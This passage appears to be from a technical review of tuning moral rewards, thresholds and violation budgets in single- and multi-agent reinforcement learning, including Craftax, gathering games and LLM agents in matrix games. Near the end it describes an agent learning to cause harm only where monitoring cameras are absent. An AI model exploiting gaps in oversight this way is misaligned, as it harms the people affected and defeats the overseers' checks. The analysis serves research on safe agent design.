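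Slack adapts better, since the agent measures it from the best action available, but it permits more harm as the horizon grows. Under Skalse and colleagues' bound, a slack of 0.01 can permit a loss of 0.1 in moral return at γ = 0.9, and 10 at γ = 0.999. In one of Alcaraz's taxi grids, an agent with a slack of 1 cut across the pavement, gaining reward but committing one violation. On a map with ten such shortcuts, the same slack would permit all ten violations.

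A longer horizon also leaves less room for error. Li and Czarnecki consider a car that has a moral reward of −1 for a collision. When the agent learns capped values, errors in the neural network can make safe actions look worse than the threshold unless they are smaller than

(1 − 1/γ) × threshold

With a threshold of −0.1, this margin is 0.011 at γ = 0.9 and only 0.001 at γ = 0.99. Li and Czarnecki therefore replaced the fixed threshold with slack. They report that a car trained at a four-way intersection performed no worse on a ring road. This is policy transfer, so it doesn't show whether the same slack would have suited a car trained on the ring road.

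Setting the slack as a proportion removes the need to know the scale of the rewards. Skalse and colleagues suggest a fraction of the best action's value. If the moral reward is made up of penalties, this gives no slack when the best action is harmless, and more slack the more harm the best action does. Alcaraz suggests a fraction of the range between the best and worst actions. With a fraction of 10%, the agent with the three options above has a slack of 0.1 and picks the harmless one. Adding a fourth option with a moral value of −10 would raise the slack to 1, and the agent would pick the option with −1 instead.

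The effect of a threshold also depends on the number of people. If the moral return adds up harm to everyone, a threshold set for a building with 20 people allows a tenth as much harm per person in a building with 200. If the moral return is an average over people instead, pushing one person lowers it by 0.05 in the first building and by 0.005 in the second, so a slack of 0.01 forbids the push in the smaller building but permits it in the larger one.

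## Limits on every episode compared with weights and average limits

Suppose two delivery robots each push one person per shift on average. The steady robot pushes one person in every shift and earns 100 task points. The erratic robot pushes nobody in nine shifts out of ten and ten people in the tenth, and earns 105 points a shift. Both stay within an average limit of one push per shift. If each push subtracts w points, both robots lose w points a shift on average, so a weighted sum favours the erratic robot whatever the value of w.

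A designer who wants to rule out that tenth shift has to judge each shift separately. For example, deliveries could count only if the robot pushes at most one person. This rule is a utility, a formula that turns task return and moral return into one number. If the designer applies it to the averages, the steady robot scores 100 and the erratic one 105, since both average one push. If the designer applies it to each shift and then averages the results, the steady robot still scores 100, but the erratic one scores 94.5 because its tenth shift earns nothing.

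The technical names for the two criteria are scalarised expected returns (the utility of the averages) and expected scalarised returns (the average of the utilities). They differ only for non-linear utilities, because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, give the example of a power plant. If the law limits its emissions over a whole year, the operator can let them vary from day to day, but if the plant pays a fine for every day above a limit, the operator has to consider each day's emissions separately.

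The gap between the criteria can be large. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes a policy whose average returns are 50% higher than another's on both objectives, but whose utility is zero in every episode. This can happen if each episode brings 3 points for one objective and none for the other, and the utility is the smaller of the two scores.

Judging each episode separately prevents bad episodes only if the utility penalises them heavily. In an example by Hayes and colleagues, the utility is the sum of the squares of two returns. The first lottery gives (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal chances, and the second gives (1, 3) nine times in ten and (10, 2) otherwise. Applying the utility to the average returns favours the first lottery by 18 to 12. Computing the utility of each outcome and then averaging favours the second by 19.4 to 19, because squaring gives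 its rare return of 10 so much weight.

### A utility with an allowance

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley do this in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* with a smooth version of a thresholded ordering:

utility = gate × task return − c × v

gate = 1 / (1 + e^(−12 × (k + 0.5 − v)))

Here v is the number of violations in the episode, k is the number the designer allows, and c is the penalty for each violation. With k = 1, the gate is 0.998 after one violation and 0.002 after two. If c is 1, an episode with a task return of 34 is worth 34 with no violations, 32.9 with one and −1.9 with two.

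As in thresholded Q-learning, an agent that chooses by future reward alone would ignore how much of its allowance it has already used. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains that many standard methods fail when a non-linear utility applies to each episode's total reward, because the utility of that total is not the sum of the utilities of the individual rewards. Singh and colleagues therefore add the running totals of task and moral reward to the agent's observations.

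They also turn the utility of the whole episode into a reward for each step:

step reward = utility of the totals after the step − utility of the totals before it

When the agent adds up these differences, the intermediate terms cancel and the sum equals the utility of the episode. An agent with 20 task points and one violation loses about 21 points when it commits a second. An agent that exceeds its allowance in the opening steps loses little at that point, but each later task point is worth only 0.25% of its usual value. The cancellation is exact only without discounting. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in the main experiments, Singh and colleagues measured a bias of up to 3 to 4 points of return.

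### The Craftax comparison

Singh and colleagues ran their tests in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and explores randomly generated levels. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) designed the game to require long-term planning and found that existing methods made little progress in it. Singh and colleagues used a standard learning algorithm, so their agents probably encountered mainly the temptations of the early game.

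They defined three dilemmas and trained separate agents for each:

- **No Killing:** killing a harmless creature, such as a cow, is a violation. It is an easy source of food, but the agent can also grow plants.
- **Sustainability:** each unit of wood beyond eight per episode is a violation.
- **Proportional Force:** killing a hostile creature from more than five squares away is a violation.

Every violation has a moral reward of −10. Singh and colleagues compared a fixed penalty, with or without ending the episode after too many violations; a weighted sum with five weights from 0.1 to 10; the Lagrangian method with average limits from 0.5 to 4 violations; and the per-episode utility. Including variants and controls, they did 183 training runs of a billion steps each, three for every setting. They then tested all the agents without penalties and counted every violation. The game's achievement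 record registers only the first kill of each type of creature, so it would have left out most repeat violations.

The four methods had almost the same average results. The agent with no moral reward scored 37.05 and killed a harmless creature in 95% of No Killing episodes. Bringing violations close to zero lowered the score to about 31 or 32 under every method, a loss of roughly 16%. When Singh and colleagues plotted average return against average violations, the results from all four methods fell along the same curve. They had expected this, because weighted sums can reach the best trade-offs between two averages.

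The agents differed in how they spread their violations over episodes. The table compares three No Killing agents with similar returns.

| Agent | Return | Episodes with a kill | Episodes with more than one | Average kills in worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode, one kill allowed | 34.2 | 56% | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average limit 0.5 | 34.3 | 48% | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted, w = 0.1 | 35.3 | 76% | 13.8% | 2.20 |

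The per-episode agent kept to its allowance most reliably, though its lead over the Lagrangian agent is small. Its lead over the weighted agent is larger, partly because of the choice of weights. In this dilemma extra return comes with extra kills, although Singh and colleagues call the comparison generous to the weighted agent because of its higher return. Another weighted agent had a return of 32.9, and its worst tenth averaged only 1.18. A weight in between would probably have matched the return of 34.2 with a worst tenth between 1.18 and 2.20.

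As a control, Singh and colleagues gave a weighted agent the same running totals to observe. It scored 32.5, close to the ordinary weighted agent's 32.9, with a worst tenth of 1.12. The extra information alone changed little, which supports the explanation that the utility made the difference.

On Sustainability, the gap was much wider. At a return of about 34.5, the per-episode agent had more than one violation in 10% of episodes, and the Lagrangian agent did in 55%. In their worst tenth of episodes, they averaged 1.14 and 3.73 violations respectively. The per-episode agent's two figures can't both describe the same pool of episodes, because if a tenth of them had at least two violations, the worst tenth would average at least 2. Singh and colleagues may have averaged the three training runs separately, and they mention that one run collapsed. They also report that a single weighted agent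 did best on averages in this region. The gap between the per-episode and Lagrangian agents is probably in the right direction, but its size is uncertain.

Proportional Force hardly tested anything. Even the agent with no moral reward struck from a distance only about once in 70,000 steps.

### More kills, more evenly spread

Singh and colleagues argue that averages are the wrong target because good conduct in one episode does not restore a creature harmed in another. That is true, but it is a reason to count every death, including deaths in different episodes. The shares in the table imply that the per-episode agent did slightly worse by that count, with about 0.56 kills per episode compared with about 0.49 for the Lagrangian agent.

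Judging each episode separately makes more sense when harm grows faster than the number of violations. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that assigns three workers to tasks with toxic substances. A dose that is harmless once can injure someone who receives it every day for a month, so the total over the month matters as well as the average. The same applies to the delivery robot if the people it pushes in one shift are all patients on the same ward.

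The example also shows that limiting harm over one period may not be enough. A worker can be harmed by a large dose in one day, by a month's total, or by low exposure over years. Mertens and colleagues argue that the employer has to consider all three, while existing methods apply a non-linear utility to single steps, whole episodes or averages over episodes, but not to all of these at once. Similarly, a robot limited to one push per shift could still push the same person every day.

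### The charge inside the allowance

The per-episode utility replaces the moral weight with an allowance k and a charge c, but the suitable value of c turned out to depend on the dilemma. Singh and colleagues set c at 1, below the return they expected from a violation, so that the agent would have a reason to use its allowance. In No Killing, a violation added about 2.5 points of return, a gain of 1.5 after the charge. In Sustainability, it added about 1.1, a gain of only 0.1 after the charge, and the agent made little use of its allowance.

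Both dilemmas take place in the same game with the same task rewards. They differ only in which act counts as wrong, and that was enough to make a reasonable penalty almost too high. Within the allowance, the penalty c works exactly like a moral weight, so the agent commits a violation when the gain exceeds c. A designer who moves to a new environment therefore faces the same tuning problem, on a smaller scale.

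However, a badly chosen charge does less damage than a badly chosen weight. If a violation becomes worth 25 points instead of 2.5, a charge of 1 no longer discourages it, but the gate still limits the agent to k violations. The gate multiplies the task return, so if all task rewards grow tenfold, the loss from exceeding the allowance grows tenfold too. A violation beyond the allowance benefits the agent only if it raises the episode's task return about 400-fold. For this kind of change, the gate should transfer far better than a fixed penalty.

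It transfers less well to a riskier environment. The agent maximises its average utility, so it accepts a 10% chance of exceeding the allowance if that raises its task return by more than about 11% in the other episodes. If a larger world offers risky plans that double the return, an agent with the same k and c may exceed its allowance in many episodes.

The formula also fails when the task return is negative. Suppose the delivery robot loses a point for every second and ends a slow shift at −20. With k = 1 and c = 1, the shift is worth −20 if the robot pushes nobody and about −2 if it pushes two people, because closing the gate removes most of the loss. Craftax agents with returns above 30 have no such incentive to do harm, but before using this utility on a task with ongoing penalties, a designer would have to raise the task rewards enough to keep returns from going negative.

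The runs with larger allowances raise doubts about how well the agents were trained. As k rose from 1 to 2 and 4 in No Killing, kills in the worst tenth rose from 1.04 to 1.50 and 2.10, while the return fell slightly, from 34.15 to 34.00 and 33.24. Singh and colleagues conclude that most of the temptation lies in the first kill. But the agent with k = 4 can use any policy available to the agent with k = 1, so if well trained it should not get a lower return. The agent with k = 4 also scored two points lower than the weighted agent at w = 0.1, which has almost the same objective and likewise loses 1 point per kill. With three runs per setting, some of this may be chance, but it weakens the claim that per-episode limits do not reduce the return.

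A utility still has to be chosen carefully when it is learned from data. Singh and colleagues also fitted a utility to pairs of episodes that they had ranked by their own rule. For Proportional Force, no episode in the data had more than one violation. At a task return of 40, the fitted utility scored three violations higher than one (−21.9 against −26.2). A utility learned where violations are rare could therefore be badly wrong where they are common.

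The study is a preprint under review and covers only one game. Singh and colleagues did not reuse k or c in a different environment, so the argument for transfer is based on the form of the utility.

### Putting the remaining budget into the state

An earlier method, *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), enforces a stricter limit. It gives the agent a budget of violations for each episode and adds the remaining budget to the state. The agent earns its ordinary task reward until it exceeds the budget, after which it receives a penalty of n at every step instead. Sootla and colleagues prove that if n is infinite, the best policy stays within the budget with probability one, provided that some policy can, but in practice n has to be finite.

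They compared Sauté with the Lagrangian method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal near an unsafe area, with a budget of 20 steps in that area. During training, the Lagrangian agent averaged 19.2 unsafe steps, but a tenth of its episodes reached 52 or more. The Sauté agent averaged 0.19, with a slightly lower task score of 2.77 against 2.96. The Lagrangian agent still met its limit, which applied only to the average. An agent with no safety term averaged 16.2, already within that limit, so the constraint did not push the multiplier up.

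An average limit can also spread harm unevenly between starting positions. Sootla and colleagues found that, on a double pendulum with no randomness, agents with an average limit put the task first from some starting positions and safety first from others. A limit on every episode rules this out.

Because the budget is part of the state, a designer can change it after training. Agents trained with a budget of 60 did about as well at 40 and 80 as agents trained for those budgets, apart from a few episodes that exceeded the budget. Training with random budgets between 5 and 100 improved safety further. Being able to change the budget is useful if a robot moves to a building with stricter rules, but Sootla and colleagues tested this only within one environment.

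The penalty n still has to be chosen. Sootla and colleagues used 200 on the pendulum, where a step's task reward lies between 0 and 1. Values from 0 to 100,000 all kept at least 95% of episodes within the budget, probably because even with a penalty of 0, an agent that overspends earns nothing more. Very large values brought back some bad episodes, which they attribute to numerical problems. A wide range of values is therefore safe on this task, but they used different values in some of their other environments, and a penalty large enough for rewards of up to 1 per step may be too small where a single step can earn 500.

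## Many agents and incomplete information

The map and the rewards determine what an agent gains from a violation when it is the only one learning, but when several agents learn in the same place, the gain also depends on what the others do.

Suppose three delivery robots share a building, and each extra robot in the empty corridor slows the others there by 1.5 seconds. A robot on its own still gains 6 points by pushing two people in the crowded corridor, so its break-even weight is 3. If the other two are already using the empty corridor, the third would need 19 seconds to get through it, so it gains 9 points by pushing and its break-even weight rises to 4.5. A weight of 4 therefore stops a lone robot from pushing people, but with three robots, two use the empty corridor and the third pushes people.

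At that point, no robot can do better by changing only its own route. Game theorists call such a set of policies a Nash equilibrium. The designer needs a weight at which good conduct by all the agents is an equilibrium, so for every agent and every way of misbehaving,

w > task return gained by departing alone / moral return lost by departing alone

In the building with three robots, w has to be above 4.5. Some environments also have a worse equilibrium at the same weight, and the agents may learn that one instead. To rule this out, the weight has to make good conduct each agent's best choice whatever the others do, which game theorists call a dominant policy.

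### The exact method and the gathering game

The single-agent method of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which computes the break-even weight from the convex hull, has an extension called the Multi-Agent Ethical Embedding Process. It handles the agents one at a time:

1. Fix the other agents' policies arbitrarily. Find this agent's best policy with moral return ranked above task return. Repeat for every agent.
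2. Fix the other agents at the policies found in step 1, and compute this agent's break-even weight as if it were alone.
3. Give all agents the largest of these weights.

Step 1 works only if each agent's morally best policy is the same whatever the others do. Step 2 assumes that an agent is most tempted when everyone else behaves well. That holds for the three robots, because the empty corridor is slowest when the other two behave well and use it. The assumption is false if misconduct spreads, for example when a robot that waits its turn for a lift never gets in because the others push ahead. Good conduct may then be an equilibrium at the computed weight but still collapse once a few agents misbehave.

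The worked example is the Ethical Gathering Game. Two agents collect apples on a 4-by-3 grid, and each needs 10 to survive, but one is better at gathering. Either can put apples into a shared donation box or take them out. An agent earns 1 task point for each apple it gathers, and loses 1 for each apple it donates and 1 for each step on which it has too few to survive. The moral reward is +0.7 for donating a surplus apple while the box has room, and −1 for taking an apple without needing it. Because the penalty is larger than the bonus, an agent can't gain by donating an apple and taking it back.

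With room for five apples in the box, the weaker gatherer needed a weight of 2.6 and the stronger one 1.6, so both received 2.6. With room for one apple the weight was 2.2, and with room for fifteen it was 1.9. Changing the size of the box was therefore enough to make a computed weight too low, since 1.9 is sufficient for the largest box but not for the middle one. When the agents trained with the weight computed for their box size, both survived in all 50 test runs. Without a moral reward, the weaker agent died in 60% of runs.

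A designer could instead have the agents rank moral return first. In this game, agents that did so also survived, but the stronger one finished with about five fewer apples than under the weighted sum. Ranking also requires control over how the agents learn, and in a shared environment the designer may control only the rewards while other people choose the learning algorithms. This is the main argument for putting the moral priority into a weight.

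### A larger gathering game

The exact method keeps a table with a value for every action in every state. For the small game, the table had 129,024 values after the states were simplified, for example by treating all surpluses of apples alike. The full-sized game has more than 10⁶⁴ states, so no computer could store the table.

Mayoral Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2024), in *An approximate process for designing ethical environments with multi-agent reinforcement learning*, replaced the tables with neural networks. They trained agents at a deliberately high weight of 10 to get a reference policy, then trained them again with no moral reward. For each agent, they calculated the weight at which the two results were worth the same. In a game with three agents, the only strong gatherer had a task return of −98.18 and a moral return of 19.61 under the reference policy, and −43.62 and 0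 without a moral reward:

(98.18 − 43.62) / 19.61 = 2.78

They rounded this up to 2.8 and retrained, and the agent's moral return was 18.78, close to the reference. On a map twice the size with five agents, the same procedure gave 2.6. In both games, all agents survived every test run, whereas without a moral reward they never all survived.

This ratio compares a world where everyone behaves well with one where nobody does, but an equilibrium depends on what one agent gains by changing its behavior while the others keep theirs. Retraining confirmed that a weight of 2.8 was high enough, but a lower weight might have been enough too, since no weights between 0 and 2.8 were tested.

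A later version by Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, searches that gap. It first trains a reference policy with an algorithm that ranks moral return above task return. During this training, a shared network that receives all the agents' observations estimates their returns, although each agent acts on its own view. A procedure called the Ethical Weight Finder then looks for the lowest weight that reproduces the reference policy's conduct:

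1. Start with the range from 0 to 10 and train agents at the midpoint.
2. If their combined moral return is within 4 points of the reference, continue with the lower half of the range. Otherwise, continue with the upper half.
3. Stop when the range is narrower than 0.2, and keep its upper end.

They applied this to two games, each with five agents who each needed 40 apples within 500 steps. Strong gatherers picked up an apple in 85% of attempts and weak gatherers in 15%. The search gave a weight of 2.5 for the first game, which had two strong gatherers, and 1.72 for the second, which had four. New agents then trained independently with these weights. All five survived in 100% of test episodes in the first game and 98% in the second, compared with 10% and 66% for agents without a moral reward.

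Here are the weights for all the versions of the game:

| Agents | Map | Box holds | Apples to survive | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 × 3 | 1 | 10 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 4 × 3 | 5 | 10 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 4 × 3 | 15 | 10 | 1.9 |
| 3, one strong | 16 × 16 | 10 | 15 | 2.8 |
| 5, two strong | 16 × 32 | 10 | 15 | 2.6 |
| 5, two strong | 16 × 32 | 15 | 40 | 2.5 |
| 5, four strong | 16 × 32 | 15 | 40 | 1.72 |

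This is the closest published case of taking a moral weight from a small environment to a large one, but the researchers recomputed the weight for every version instead of reusing one. Reusing the 1.72 from the other game would presumably have failed in the game with two strong gatherers, since even 2.34 failed the test there during the search. Failing means only that combined moral return fell more than 4 points short, and the agents might still have survived.

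The weights in the table also changed little between a grid of 12 squares and one of 512. The larger maps contain more occasions to donate an apple, but each one involves the same trade, as with the delivery robot's hundred corridors. Donating an apple loses 1 task point and uses up a step in which the agent could, at best, have gathered another. Keeping it therefore gains between 1 and 2 task points and loses 0.7 moral points, so the break-even weight is roughly between 1.4 and 2.9. Every weight in the table falls in this range. If apples were worth 10 points each, the range would be 14 to 29, and every weight in the table would be too low.

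The tolerance of 4 points is also set by hand as an amount of moral return, so it has the same weakness as a threshold. The reference agents' moral returns add up to about 40 in the game with two strong gatherers and 29 in the game with four, so the same tolerance allows a shortfall of 10% in the first and 14% in the second. Adding up the returns can also let one agent's good conduct hide another's bad conduct.

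The search kept the weight low because agents with a weight of 5 or more earned clearly less task return and hardly any more moral return. A designer who wants one weight for many versions of the game might still accept less task return, because a weight of 3 should be high enough for every version in the table.

### Prosocial rewards in different games

The moral reward in the gathering game is for particular acts. An agent can also have a reward that depends on how others are doing. An early example comes from Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, who adapted a model from behavioural economics:

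reward = own reward − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which the agent is ahead)

The α term works like envy and the β term like guilt. Hughes and colleagues compare players' running totals, in which older rewards count less, because players rarely earn rewards at the same moment.

Each term was tested in two five-player games. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In *Harvest*, apples grow back more slowly when fewer remain nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. Players in both games can also fine each other.

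In Cleanup, guilt helped but envy did not. Hughes and colleagues explain that guilt makes it less rewarding to stay in the orchard while others clean. In Harvest, guilt brought a small improvement and envy a much larger one, even when only one player in five was envious. They explain that envious players fine those who get ahead, which discourages overharvesting. Both feelings act as an early warning, because inequality appears long before the orchard fails.

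A designer who found that guilt solved Cleanup and reused it in Harvest would therefore get only a small benefit, and one who took envy from Harvest to Cleanup would get none. The two games need different terms, so the designer has to choose the right term before tuning its weight. The weights also differ a hundredfold. In a sweep over values, Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α at 5 and β at 0.05.

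Later work gives each agent a social value orientation, which is a target for how reward should be divided between itself and the group, expressed as an angle. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) describes one version, in which an agent loses reward equal to a weight times the gap between its target angle and the actual one. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) tests this method in Cleanup and another game, HarvestPatch. Agents with more generous targets behaved more generously, but in both games they were somewhat more selfish than their targets.

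The target should transfer well because it describes a division of reward, which means the same thing if every reward in the game grows tenfold. But the penalty for missing the target doesn't grow with the rewards, so the weight would have to grow instead. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) avoids this by building an agent's reward directly from its own reward and the average reward of the others. Both parts grow together, so the same angle leads to the same choices.

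A prosocial reward that works when all agents play to the end may also have unintended effects when some finish earlier. *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2021) compares two ways of adding up the group's rewards over time. They are equivalent if all agents play for equally long, but can encourage different behaviour if they don't.

### Language models in five matrix games

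Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a language model with 2 billion parameters on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompt gave the payoffs and both players' last moves, with neutral labels for the two actions. The opponent was either another learning model or tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that copies the other player's previous move. Different copies of the model trained on different rewards:

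- **Game:** the model's own points.
- **Deontological:** a penalty ξ of 3 for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated, and nothing else.
- **Utilitarian:** both players' points added together.
- **Game plus deontological:** the model's own points and the penalty.

Against tit-for-tat, the model trained on game points learned to defect. The deontological and utilitarian models learned to cooperate. The model trained on both points and the penalty cooperated about half the time overall, but avoided defecting against a cooperator.

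Tennant and colleagues call constant defection a classic equilibrium against tit-for-tat. But an agent that plans ahead would do better by cooperating, even without a moral reward, if its discount factor is above 1/3. Cooperation earns 3 points a round, while constant defection earns 4 once and then 1 a round. The model's defection suggests that training credited it only with the points from the current round. An agent that short-sighted needs a penalty above 1 for defecting to make it cooperate with tit-for-tat.

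They then tested the models on four other games, with new action labels, against an opponent that moved at random. The deontological model kept to its norm almost perfectly in all of them. The utilitarian model cooperated nearly every time, even in Defective Coordination, where each player earns 4 points if both defect and only 1 if both cooperate. It had apparently learned to cooperate, which maximised total points in the training game, rather than to maximise total points in general.

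Some of the apparent success may come from the labels and layout of the prompts. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the labels used in training, the selfish model appeared moral and the others appeared worse. When they reversed both the rows and the columns of the payoff table, the selfish model also looked more cooperative than the moral ones. But the deontological model did respond to its partner, since it mostly defected after the partner defected and almost never after the partner cooperated.

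All of these tests concern policy transfer, so they leave open whether a penalty of 3 would work for a model trained on one of the other games. The published payoffs allow a rough calculation. The table shows how many points a player in the model's position gains in one round by defecting instead of cooperating:

| Game | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner moves at random |
|---|---|---|---|
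| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Chicken | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | −3 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Defective Coordination | −1 | 4 | 1.5 |

A penalty of 3 is larger than every number in the last column, so it should be enough to deter a short-sighted agent in all five games if its partner moves at random. It would not be enough in Defective Coordination if the partner has just cooperated and the agent expects it to defect next, because defecting then gains the agent 4 points. The norm is a bigger problem than the weight in that game, because raising the penalty to 5 would enforce the norm but also discourage the pair from moving to mutual defection, which is better for both.

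The Stag Hunt row shows why making mutual cooperation an equilibrium may not be enough. If both players cooperate, neither gains by defecting, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even without a penalty. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and players who start there have no reason to leave it. The deontological penalty doesn't help them, because it applies only after a partner has cooperated.

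### What agents and rewards cannot detect

A narrow view can change the weight an agent needs in surprising ways. Take the robot that gains 1 point by cutting a blind corner. With a person behind one corner in ten, it slows down only if the weight exceeds 10. Now the owner adds a sensor that detects some of these people and never gives a false alarm. The robot slows down at an alarm if w is above 1, but a silent sensor makes it less likely that anyone is there, so the robot needs a larger weight to slow down without an alarm:

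| People the sensor detects | Weight needed to slow down without an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 80% | 46 |
| 99% | 901 |

At a weight of 20, the robot without a sensor slows down at every corner and hits nobody. With the 80% sensor and the same weight, it speeds past whenever there is no alarm and hits someone at 2% of corners. If 20 accurately reflects how bad a collision is relative to lost time, the robot is right to save the time. If the designer chose 20 to prevent collisions altogether, the weight is too low for a robot with this sensor. Only a perfect sensor avoids the problem, because the robot then hits nobody at any weight above 1.

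A controlled experiment would train the same agents on the same map with different views and compare the weights they need. The gathering-game studies can't provide this comparison because they also changed the map, the number of agents and the learning algorithm when they went from a view of the whole small grid to a 9-by-9 window.

Some violations may also go undetected, so that they don't affect the moral reward. If half of all violations go undetected at random, each one lowers the agent's expected return by half as much, and the designer can compensate by doubling the weight. But no weight is enough if the agent can tell which violations will go undetected. A robot whose moral reward comes from corridor cameras can learn to push people in corridors without cameras, and raising the weight makes those corridors more attractive relative to the monitored ones.

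With several agents, the reward may reflect the harm but not who caused it. If five robots share the penalty for each push equally, the robot that pushes loses only a fifth of it. If a weight of 3 would deter a robot that bore the whole penalty, the weight must now be 15, and it must increase further as more robots are added.

A moral reward in a simulator can also depend on facts that are unavailable elsewhere. The inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues need every player's reward, both as an observation and to calculate their own reward. Tennant and colleagues point out that their utilitarian reward requires both players' payoffs or a reliable estimate of them, while their deontological reward requires only remembering the partner's last move. The gathering game's moral reward is also easy to calculate, because it depends on the agent's own apples and the state of the box.

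If the missing fact is part of what the agent observes, the trained policy can't work as intended without it. If only the reward depends on the fact, the agent can still act, but nobody can use that reward to retrain it in the new environment. Constraints have the same problem, because a learned multiplier or a violation budget also requires someone to count violations.

One possible solution is for the agent to learn a model of the moral reward while it is available. *Value Internalization* (2024) tests this with a simulated caregiver that rewards an agent when another player reaches a green square. The agent can help by carrying away a boulder that blocks the other player's path. An agent that had learned to generate the caregiver's reward internally continued to help in new grids. But the agent apparently had no competing task reward, so the result doesn't show how large a task reward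 it would take to stop the agent from helping.
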